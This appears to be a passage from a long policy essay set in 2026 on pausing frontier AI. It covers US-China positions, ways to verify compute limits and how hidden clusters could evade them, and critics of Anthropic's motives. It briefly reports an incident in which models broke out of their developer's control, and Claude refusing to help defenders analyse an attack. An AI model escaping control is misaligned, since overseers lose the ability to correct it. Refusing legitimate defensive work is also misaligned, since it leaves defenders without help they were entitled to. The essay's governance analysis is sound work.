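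Trump may believe that no lead is large enough. IANS reports that when he signed the accord with the labs on 29 September, he said there would be a winner and a loser and probably no second place. If the first country to reach some level of AI wins everything, giving up even a month is a risk, but a small one unless that level is near. Trump hasn't said what winning would mean. If that level is near, so are the systems that Amodei says nobody yet knows how to control, and Trump's argument then depends on his view that they are not dangerous.

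Several other people in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead before it slowed down, but none could say how far would be enough. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) compares the mood to the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. Satellite photographs later showed that it had only a handful. The comparison fits the present gap in models, which many tests have measured. It is less reassuring about a long stop, because even an overrated rival can catch up while the leader makes no progress.

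### China's official position

China's government says people must stay in control of AI, but it has not endorsed a limit on developing it. Xi said at the White House that China and the US had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He proposed no threshold or timetable. After Amodei's essay, the foreign ministry called for open and inclusive development and warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" could disrupt efforts to govern AI.

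These statements fit the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in October 2023. It supports human control, risk testing and a role for the United Nations, and it opposes blocs that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In 2025 China also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, with its headquarters in Shanghai. The initiative might be compatible with a limit negotiated with every country, but almost certainly not with one that American companies designed and that was combined with chip controls.

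Trump claimed before the summit that China, like him, wanted to leave AI as it was. Xi's remarks don't disprove this, since a leader can call for human control without wanting anyone to slow down. The two governments agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Neither measure restricts what a lab may build, but the channel could help the governments avoid mistaking an escaped model for a deliberate attack.

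Days before the summit, world leaders had proposed controls on AI without the support of the United States or China, according to a headline in UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026). In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) had seen little sign of an AI arms-control agreement between the two countries, and wrote that only money and physical resources constrained the race. The summit gave the two governments a channel for talking about AI, but money and physical resources remained the main constraints.

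### What a rival could observe

A government that agreed to stop would want to know whether the other side had stopped too. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) covers unilateral methods of checking, such as satellites and spies, which a country can use without its rival's permission, and bilateral methods, such as inspections, which require consent.

Large data centres are the easiest target for a global limit because satellites can photograph the big buildings, cooling equipment and heavy power lines that a one-gigawatt site needs. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* therefore proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Each country could check much of the other's compliance from space. But the limit would not cover existing chips, which a lab could move from serving customers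 to research.

Smaller sites are much easier to hide. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, would draw about 14 megawatts including servers and cooling, which an ordinary industrial site might use. At 40% of their top speed, the chips could perform 10^25 operations in about a month, enough to cross the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Leading labs now use much more computation than that, but a secret programme with newer chips and better algorithms could do more with the same power.

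Governments could also track AI chips from the factory. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones, so an agreement could require each chip to have a serial number and a registered location. This would be harder for the millions of AI chips already in use, because no complete public register shows where they are. Smuggled chips don't appear in official sales records, and a register kept only by Western companies would not include chips made in China.

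The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally save a record of the weights in their memory, so that inspectors could check what the chips were doing. The lab would keep a log of its training, and an inspector could rerun parts of the training to see whether they produced the recorded weights. The inspector would also have to know where the chips were, since a lab could do forbidden training on unregistered chips.

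Reinforcement learning makes limits on training harder to verify, because while a model attempts its tasks, the chips do the same kind of work as when they serve customers. An inspector who saw only power use could easily confuse the two. Research is even harder to observe. A better training method may fit in a short document, and a lab can develop it through many experiments that are each too small to break a rule.

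*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes using several independent verification methods, so that a country would have to defeat all of them to cheat. These include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may be the best way to detect secret research, because a large project needs many people who know what it is for. But whistleblowers face far greater risks in China than in the United States. Much of the equipment also doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined attacker.

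Fist and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on such technology now, so that governments that distrust each other can make agreements. The lab employees made a similar request in July. Secure hardware takes years to design and install, so a government that waits until it wants an agreement may have no way to verify that the other side is complying.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full treaty text. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of AI training and restricted research that could lead to superintelligence. People could keep using safe, current AI applications. The restrictions would last until developers could proceed without the dangers the treaty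 is meant to prevent.

The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The monitoring threshold is that low so that a hidden cluster just below it would be useless for a prohibited run, even if it ran for months. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

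The limit is also low enough to affect universities and ordinary companies. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, so a well-funded research group can buy them. A higher limit would intrude on fewer people but leave more room for cheating. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers do more within the limit, but an outside government would find this restriction the hardest to check.

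Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up the US technological lead, might leak sensitive information through inspections, and would hurt industry and financial markets. In the illustration, a joint stop preserves the lead, but the stop lasts only six months. A halt of many years would give a follower time to build better chips and learn how to use the models it already had, while the leader could not move further ahead.

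They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous. Someone who puts the risk at a fraction of a percent will disagree. The treaty is still more useful than a general call for a global pause, because critics can dispute its specific limits and negotiators could raise or lower them.

### The comparison with nuclear arms control

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear arsenals, shows that rivals can verify limits without trusting each other. The two countries signed it in 2010 and agreed to deploy no more than 1,550 strategic warheads each. They exchanged data, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, Albertson (2026) judges that the treaty largely worked and argues that a successor should focus on inspections and sharing information rather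 than numerical limits.

New START also shows how such treaties can end. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later. The United States had no means of forcing Russia to let inspectors back in. But if China expelled inspectors from its data centres, the American government would at least be warned that it could no longer rely on an AI agreement.

China's record on nuclear arms control is more discouraging. Beijing refuses to discuss nuclear limits with the United States until its arsenal reaches parity, according to The American Conservative's *Salvaging a New START* (2026). If it takes the same view of AI, it will not negotiate a limit while it is behind. But waiting is safer with nuclear weapons, because a smaller arsenal can still deter an attack. A country that thinks its rival is about to build superintelligence may prefer a joint stop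 to losing.

Weapons are also easier to count than AI capabilities, which can improve greatly through new ideas alone. Companies earn billions of dollars by renting out computing power in AI data centres. Every such data centre has legitimate customers, so inspectors would have to detect a forbidden use of permitted equipment. Biology presents a similar problem. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in institutes that also did civilian research.

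### Would countries keep their word?

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, thinks a global pause would fail even if the monitoring worked. It argues that every government and computer company would have to take part, though they don't trust one another and would not want foreigners inspecting their best technology. Anyone who expected AI to bring military or commercial power would have a strong incentive to break the pause, and if a large country did, the others could not force it to comply. The group concludes that an effective pause would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide.

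Anthropic promised in June to help develop ways of verifying a slowdown. The group replies that knowing what to do is seldom the obstacle. When it earlier tried to promote a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, it found that the hard part was getting rival governments to commit.

A global limit on AI would not need the consent of every country and company, at least for a few years. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75% and China's at 15%, so an agreement between those two governments would cover about 90% of it. Other governments would matter if labs moved abroad or rented chips there, so the agreement would have to cover exports and foreign data centres. Those governments would also have good reason to resent rules that two superpowers had made for them.

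The amount of surveillance needed depends on the limit. A cap on gigawatt data centres would affect a few dozen companies and wouldn't involve personal computers. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would apply much more widely, and any compute limit would have to be lowered over time as algorithms improved. The Internet Governance Project is therefore right that a permanent ban on superintelligence would need more and more intrusive monitoring, but a two-year speed limit would need much less.

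Whether countries would defect depends, as it does for labs, on how dangerous their leaders think AI is. The project doubts that recursive self-improvement will produce an all-powerful system, so it expects governments to think they would gain more than they risk by defecting. Trump has the same view of the danger, though a serious accident could change it faster than negotiation could.

Countries can only partly enforce a global limit on AI. No court can compel the United States or China to comply, but each can respond to cheating by resuming its own work, restricting trade or cutting off chips. Resuming work is the most credible response, because a country that has lost faith in an agreement will want to do so anyway. This response works only if the country discovers the cheating early enough.

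In the illustration, six months of secret Chinese work cuts the US lead from nine months to three. If American intelligence discovered the work after two months and the labs restarted at once, the lead would be seven months. A hidden programme would probably also have fewer chips, and at a quarter of normal speed it would gain only half a month before being discovered. The United States could therefore accept somewhat imperfect verification, as long as it was confident of detecting a large programme within a few months.

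China has no lead to protect it if American labs break an agreement to stop. If they secretly continued through a six-month stop, China would end it 15 months behind instead of nine. China would therefore have good reason to demand inspectors inside the American labs. But after the September summit, Trump said that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up".

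## How rivals and critics interpret each position

In September 2026, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, both accused Dario Amodei of using safety as a cover for shutting out competitors. Sacks meant American start-ups, and the newspaper meant China. Other people think Amodei is sincerely afraid, and some of them think he is asking for far too little.

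Rivals and critics direct most of their suspicion at calls to limit every lab. A lab that delays only its own work asks nothing of its rivals, so critics can accuse it of little more than seeking publicity.

### Regulatory capture

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Five months earlier Sacks had called loss of control and widespread job loss legitimate worries, but said people were exaggerating them. By August 2026 he was calling Amodei's plan for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

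On this view, Anthropic wants rules that it can afford and start-ups can't. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major American airline). But the board controlled routes and fares and decided whether the market needed another airline; it didn't regulate safety. After Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, new airlines entered even though the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still had to certify them as safe. Amodei wants AI regulation modelled on the FAA, and such regulation need not keep newcomers out. An agency that set the pace of AI development would have a power closer to the board's.

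Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026). The details of Anthropic's June framework support him on the smallest firms. It would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), so the "three guys in a garage" in Townhall's *What’s Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026) would be exempt. The charge is stronger for companies just big enough to be covered, and for open-weight developers, who can't guarantee safeguards on their models.

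Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 does less to clear the company of suspicion. When it endorsed the law, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier labs already followed, so it gave up little by supporting them.

Critics also distrust the proposed evaluators. Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that some of METR's money comes from Open Philanthropy, a funder with personal ties to Anthropic. One of its founders, Holden Karnofsky, has joined the company, and his wife, Amodei's sister, is Anthropic's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a large financial tie to the company it evaluates.

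Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) goes further, alleging that Anthropic's circle directly controls the institutions that would regulate AI. Shared donors and a marriage are far from control, and some of those donors cared about AI safety before they could have profited from it. Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor whom Townhall names, was funding AI safety work years before Anthropic existed. Still, a regulator that wanted rivals to trust its evaluators would choose ones with no ties to any lab.

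### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other part of the government could suspend it. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that these conditions leave out harms such as AI-powered fraud, and that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of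 2025.

The $1 billion threshold drew the most attention, but proving the danger in time may be a greater obstacle. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, over a hundred times the threshold. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that the department would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. States would lose the power to suspend a model themselves. Calvin concluded that the bill would protect people less than existing law does. His comments appear in Zvi's post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* on the blog thezvi.

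Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House that summer, which would give regulators more power to write rules and order an emergency shutdown. He also objected that nobody would license the auditors. Labs could pay them, so auditors would compete by offering low prices and lenient audits, much as factory auditors did in Gujarat.

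These faults count against Anthropic, but they don't fit Sacks's theory very well. A company that wanted to shut out competitors would ask for demanding rules that only it could meet. This draft gave regulators almost no power to make rules and would have made it harder to stop any lab. The draft looks more like an attempt to protect Anthropic from the government. The journalist Kelsey Piper suspects the company is terrified that the executive branch could make it stop at will. Anthropic had some reason to fear this, since the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

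The most damaging criticism is that the draft conflicts with Anthropic's own stated position. In June, Anthropic wrote that Congress should not override state law without federal rules at least as strong as the strongest in its framework. Alex Bores, one of the state lawmakers who called for a pacing framework in September, pointed out that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's framework and overrode state law anyway. Another critic whom Zvi quotes said the draft would have replaced almost all of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which Anthropic had helped to pass.

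Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft only put the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices, and that Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to include. Even so, Anthropic was privately asking Congress for much less than its chief executive was asking for in public. Cimino promised changes to the section on state law and said it was probably time to re-evaluate the risk thresholds. He also pointed out that a court could halt a lab's internal use of a model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi accepts that this is a big improvement but still thinks the government must be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it in court afterwards.

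### Calls made near a share offering

Anthropic filed confidentially for its share offering on 1 June 2026, and three days later it asked for the option of a coordinated slowdown. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled an old accusation that the company practises "doom marketing", advertising a product by calling it dangerously good. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) develops the accusation, arguing that safety sets Anthropic apart from its competitors and that the figures it published to show the danger, such as the share of its code that Claude writes, also showed investors how advanced it was. Anthropic released two new models five days after the call. Altman had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing".

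The dates are weaker evidence than they look. The offering took 171 days from the confidential filing to the listing, so anything Amodei said between June and mid-November would have been close to the share sale. He also had other reasons to speak in September, including the Hugging Face break-in. He had asked the Senate for testing and auditing of AI models in 2023, three years before the offering. Alberto considers him "mostly honest" partly because he called for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it.

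The evidence that the warnings were a sales pitch is mixed. Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that global markets dipped on the Monday after the September essay, and that Anthropic was expected to seek a valuation of $2 trillion. Hot Air puts the valuation at listing at about $1.5 trillion. Many things could explain the lower valuation, but it is hard to argue that talk of a slowdown had raised the price. Amodei also published his second essay 11 days after the shares began trading, when the company already had the money. A cynic can answer that executives usually have to wait months after a listing to sell their own shares, so they still profit from a high price.

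Critics also accuse labs of wanting a slowdown when they are ahead. Olson reports that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly warned that the leading labs could use one to preserve their lead. Amodei's positions fit this accusation, since he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when OpenAI had the best model, but favours pacing now that Anthropic is at or near the front. They also fit his own explanation, that there was little to learn from the models of 2023. But Musk and Hassabis, whose labs Alberto places behind Anthropic and OpenAI, also endorsed Amodei's essay, even though a freeze would keep them behind. Their support shows that a lab need not be in the lead to want a slowdown, though it doesn't prove that they are afraid, since they may hope to catch up while the leaders wait.

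A few critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the June report a "bait and switch", because its evidence was mostly about faster programming under human supervision, not AI that improves itself. That criticism now looks weak, since METR concluded in November that AI doing AI research was probably behind most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

### China's reading

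The Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" that only looked like a rational statement about safety, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The Global Times also said that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, observes that the ministry treated an executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

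Much of the critics' evidence comes from Amodei himself. He asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reports that he wrote such measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The technology policy observer Xiang Ligang called it contradictory to seek China's cooperation on pacing while trying to hold back its AI. Amodei argues that the United States can slow down only if it has a lead. His position is consistent, but he is asking China to help make the world safer while accepting a larger disadvantage.

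Some Chinese commentary focuses on commercial interests. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models. Months earlier, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) had cited an analysis showing that Anthropic's models cost dozens of times as much to use as DeepSeek's. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its valuation.

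These are state media quoting critics of an American company, but the commercial interest they describe is real. It doesn't explain everything Anthropic has done about China, though. In September 2025 the company stopped selling to businesses majority-owned by Chinese groups, which one of its executives told the Financial Times would cost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A company that cared only about sales would probably have kept those customers. The decision suggests Amodei's hostility to Beijing is sincere, which supports the Global Times' geopolitical charge but weakens the commercial one.

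### "Go ahead"

On 13 September Sacks gave Amodei and Altman an answer they may not have expected: "go ahead". In the post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they could pace it without anyone's permission. Sacks and Vice President JD Vance have also asked why anyone who believes AI will end humanity is running an AI company, according to Erickson, in *The Resurgent Doomers*. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

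1. The lab believes that developing AI at the present pace is too dangerous.
2. Anyone who believes that their own activity is too dangerous should stop it, whatever others do.
3. The lab could stop today.
4. So the lab should stop today. If it carries on, either it doesn't believe what it says about the danger or it is acting wrongly.

The usual reply is to reject the second step. Suppose ten boats fish a bay that can sustain a yearly catch of 100 tonnes, and each boat takes 20. If one boat stays in port, the other nine still take 180 tonnes and the fish still disappear. If all ten agree to take 10 tonnes each, the fish survive. A skipper can sincerely campaign for a 10-tonne quota while still catching 20, because stopping alone would ruin the skipper without saving the fish.

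That reply doesn't cover dangers that a lab creates itself. Someone who wants a law against drunk driving can't excuse driving drunk until it passes, because their own car may kill someone however carefully everyone else drives. The general acceleration of AI would continue without any one frontier lab, as the overfishing would, but a model that escapes from a lab's own servers is a danger of the lab's making. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. A lab can therefore consistently support a rule for everyone while it does work that others would do anyway, but that doesn't excuse training a model that it doubts it can control.

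In the two-lab example, a lab gained by racing when the danger was small, but did better to stop alone when its racing added enough to the risk. So the greater the danger a lab describes, the weaker its excuse for not stopping alone.

Sacks also thinks the collective problem is small because only two companies have to restrain themselves. But two companies are enough for a prisoner's dilemma, and the obvious solution is an agreement between them. Sacks wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and in the same post he told the two companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended. If he meant that they should agree with each other, he was recommending the kind of deal that antitrust lawyers warn against.

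His point about self-interest was better. A lab whose model enabled a destructive cyberattack would face huge lawsuits, and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably, so some caution is in a lab's commercial interest. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, and Anthropic's cash reserves would not cover the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei describes. Liability therefore gives a lab too little reason to avoid disasters that would bankrupt it, or human extinction, which would leave no one to sue.

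Sacks ended by saying that the labs would earn goodwill if they slowed down, and that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Within a week OpenAI had halted training of its most capable models, and Anthropic later postponed a pretraining run. Both steps were mild and neither paced the whole frontier, but they partly answered his challenge. Hot Air still responded to Anthropic's delay with the advice that "you are not cynical enough". A reader that cynical would probably dismiss any slowdown short of a complete stop.

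The way labs describe their problem also makes the accusation easier to make. Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 43* relays a warning that when the industry complains of "competitive pressure", ordinary people will take this to mean that it doesn't want to stop making money. For a company with shareholders, competitive pressure is hard to separate from the desire to keep making money.

### Critics who want much more

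Nate Soares agrees that AI is dangerous but objects to the proposed remedy. He responded to the employees' July letter clause by clause, in comments that Zvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter opens by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this is not guaranteed. Soares replied that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would be closed immediately.

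Soares was harshest about what the letter's signatories wanted to do with the extra time. They mentioned security measures and stronger oversight, but he thinks human security measures are futile once AI systems start to improve themselves in earnest. He also suspected that "emerging risks" was meant to suggest break-ins to the public and human extinction to the signatories. Zvi agreed that the phrase was as ambiguous as possible, but thought this was right because it let people with different fears sign.

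The underlying disagreement is about what researchers could do with extra time. Amodei believes that another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are good enough to teach researchers how alignment fails. Soares believes that no precaution will hold a system far more intelligent than its makers. If he is right, an extra year helps only if people use it to arrange a stop. Evidence from present models can't settle the dispute, because the two men disagree about how far lessons from those models will apply to much stronger ones.

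Other critics want stronger measures but don't share all of Soares's fears. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Zvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. They also want to bar it from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure they are aligned with human values. If the court agreed, OpenAI would have to slow down alone.

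### Support from people with little to gain

Some of the best evidence that the fear is real comes from Anthropic's competitors. Several hundred employees of OpenAI and Google signed the July letter on pacing, even though rules that protected Anthropic would not benefit them and many employees own shares or options that could lose value in a slowdown. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and now half wished it were harder. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent not to plan for one.

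Even hostile commentators often accept that the fear may be genuine. Gavin Baker, a technology investor who criticised Amodei in August, said in September that Amodei was surely sincere, but that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Townhall and The American Conservative make similar concessions.

The economist Bruce Yandle calls this combination of moral and commercial motives "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegally while the shops were shut. Reason's *Bruce Yandle* page lists an article that applies the idea to AI regulation. In Yandle's story the bootleggers and Baptists are different people, but an AI company can be both at once. Even if the company is sincere, its proposals may be bad, because honest people easily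 believe that what helps them also helps everyone else.

### What rivals said and what they changed

OpenAI's position changed considerably in 2026. On 2 June it published a plan that described the signs of recursive self-improvement as preliminary and left decisions about the pace of AI to elected governments. In July it accepted that pacing would eventually be necessary, and in September Altman backed Amodei. The break-in by OpenAI's own models happened between these statements. Other companies' positions changed less, and some companies changed only their public statements.

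| Company | Public response | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Endorsed the July letter and the September essay | Paused some training twice, added costly monitoring and promised access for evaluators, but still released Astra |
| SpaceXAI | Musk wrote "Dario is right" but expected little slowing of research | No delay announced |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis supported the essay, and senior safety staff signed the letter | No delay announced |
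| Meta | Its chief scientist signed the letter, while Zuckerberg attacked talk of doom | Reviewed its systems for escapes after the break-in |

Zvi noticed that SpaceXAI was the only conspicuous absence among the July signatories' employers. Meta withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into AI politics for the midterm elections. That left opponents of regulation with less money, but Meta may simply have concluded that the spending wasn't working.

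Companies that make or depend on open-weight models were the most worried about limits on everyone. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft warned against restrictions on open weights, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*. Like Anthropic, these companies have a clear interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs open-weight models. Olson notes that some American companies use Chinese open-weight models to save money and to avoid depending on frontier labs that might later compete with them.

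Supporters of open models can also cite the response to the break-in. Hugging Face asked Claude to help analyse the attack, Claude refused, and the defenders used a Chinese model instead. Townhall blames the refusal on the kind of rules that Anthropic now wants to make compulsory. The refusal came from Anthropic's own safeguards and no law required it, but a law that copied those safeguards could leave defenders worse equipped than attackers.

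### Costly signals and cheap talk

Outsiders can't see whether a lab is afraid, so they have to judge by what it does. A costly signal is an act that shows intent because someone without that intent would not make the sacrifice it requires. Economists call statements that require no sacrifice "cheap talk". The economist Michael Spence developed the idea of costly signals in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees even when students learn nothing useful. If studying is easier for able people, a degree can reveal ability.

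A delay can signal that a lab fears AI, but only if its cost falls within a certain range. Suppose that looking responsible is worth $1 billion to any lab, through recruits, customers and political goodwill. A worried lab also values the added safety at $3 billion, while an unworried lab places no value on it. The worried lab will accept a delay that costs up to $4 billion and the unworried lab one that costs up to $1 billion, so only a delay that costs between those amounts distinguishes them.

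| Net cost of the delay | Worried lab | Unworried lab | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | Delays | Delays | Nothing |
| $2 billion | Delays | Carries on | Which lab is worried |
| $5 billion | Carries on | Carries on | Nothing |

A lab that refuses a very expensive delay may still be worried, so the bottom row matters for the inconsistency argument. The top row matters for judging the delays of 2026. The relevant figure is the net cost, after subtracting whatever the lab gains from the delay. If a delay loses $2 billion in sales but prevents $1.5 billion in losses from theft and lawsuits, its net cost is $0.5 billion, and an unworried lab would delay too.

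In a comment on government limits on releases, quoted by Willison (2026), Dean Ball argued that delays are expensive because labs recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors match it. If that period lasts 17 weeks, each week's delay in release uses up about 6% of it. But Anthropic's six-week delay postponed a training run while the company kept selling its existing models, and it used the time to fix security problems that any company with valuable secrets would want to fix. That delay probably belongs near the top row. Holding back Mythos was a stronger signal if, as Amodei believes, Anthropic gave up a significant part of its lead by doing so.

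Calling for a law usually costs a lab less than slowing down alone. Suppose a rule would cost the leading lab $10 billion but save it $8 billion by slowing its rivals, and has a 10% chance of passing. Suppose also that the lab gains $1 billion by looking responsible when it calls for the rule. The expected cost of the rule is $200 million, which is less than that gain. When Trump rejects a slowdown within a day, the rule becomes less likely to pass, which lowers the expected cost further.

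Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie. Two drivers meeting on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash, so each can believe the other's signal about which way to turn. Labs do have a reason to lie, even when both would prefer a joint stop to a race. In the two-lab example with risks of 6% and 9%, a lab that secretly plans to race gets 4 if its rival stops and −4 if its rival races, so a lab would promise to stop whether or not it meant to. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. It explains why labs keep returning to outside evaluators, who could give rivals better evidence than a promise.

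### When asking for rules is expensive

A call for rules can also bring retaliation. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, by Dean Ball, imagines a drug company that has annoyed the government by campaigning for years for stricter regulation. When the company restricts a dangerous new drug, the government punishes it. The drug company clearly resembles Anthropic. According to Fudan University, Anthropic said that its dispute with the Pentagon would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. That dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, not over slowing down. But after February Amodei knew that this administration might punish Anthropic, and he still published an essay that Trump was likely to hate.

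Warnings also create legal risk. When a chief executive writes that AI agents could soon take over the internet, he gives future plaintiffs evidence that his company foresaw the harm. That makes a specific public warning riskier and more informative than a vague one.

Fear of retaliation may also lead a company to support rules in principle but try to weaken the government's power to enforce them. Anthropic's draft bill would have weakened that power, and critics saw a company protecting its profits. But a sincere company that feared a vindictive president might have written much the same bill.

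### Observations that would separate the readings

A company acting from fear and one acting from greed can say the same things, so the most useful evidence of motive is support for rules that would hurt the company itself. In September Townhall proposed product liability as a test. It pointed out that Amodei's essay did not mention liability, which grows with what a product does and so would be expensive for Anthropic. In November Amodei wrote that companies should remain open to lawsuits even if they obeyed the new law. That statement passes the test in words, but lobbying for a liability clause that Anthropic's own lawyers disliked would be better evidence.

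The kind of waiting period a lab supports is another test of its motives. A lab that wanted to protect its lead would prefer a rule that made everybody wait and oppose one that held back only models that advance the frontier. A revised draft bill will also be evidence about motives if it includes licensed auditors, leaves states free to be stricter, and gives the government a realistic chance of stopping a model in time.

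Later events will help test the charges about timing and leadership. If Anthropic falls behind and still asks for limits, it can't be trying to freeze a lead. If it stops asking once executives can sell their shares, the cynics will have been right. The test of the Chinese charge is whether Amodei would accept an agreement that gave Beijing something it wants, such as some relief from chip controls, in return for limits that inspectors could verify. In November he favored pursuing coordination while keeping the controls, which suggests he would not accept such an agreement yet.

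Governments could also design rules that make companies reveal what they believe. Aritang, in *WSJ Opinion*, summarises a proposal by the economist Roland Fryer to offer AI companies a choice of regulatory tracks, because regulators can't observe how risky each company is. For example, one track might let inspectors halt a lab's work immediately but cap the damages it could owe. The other might have no inspectors but impose unlimited damages and compulsory insurance. A lab that had warned of catastrophe and then chose the second track would need to explain the apparent inconsistency.
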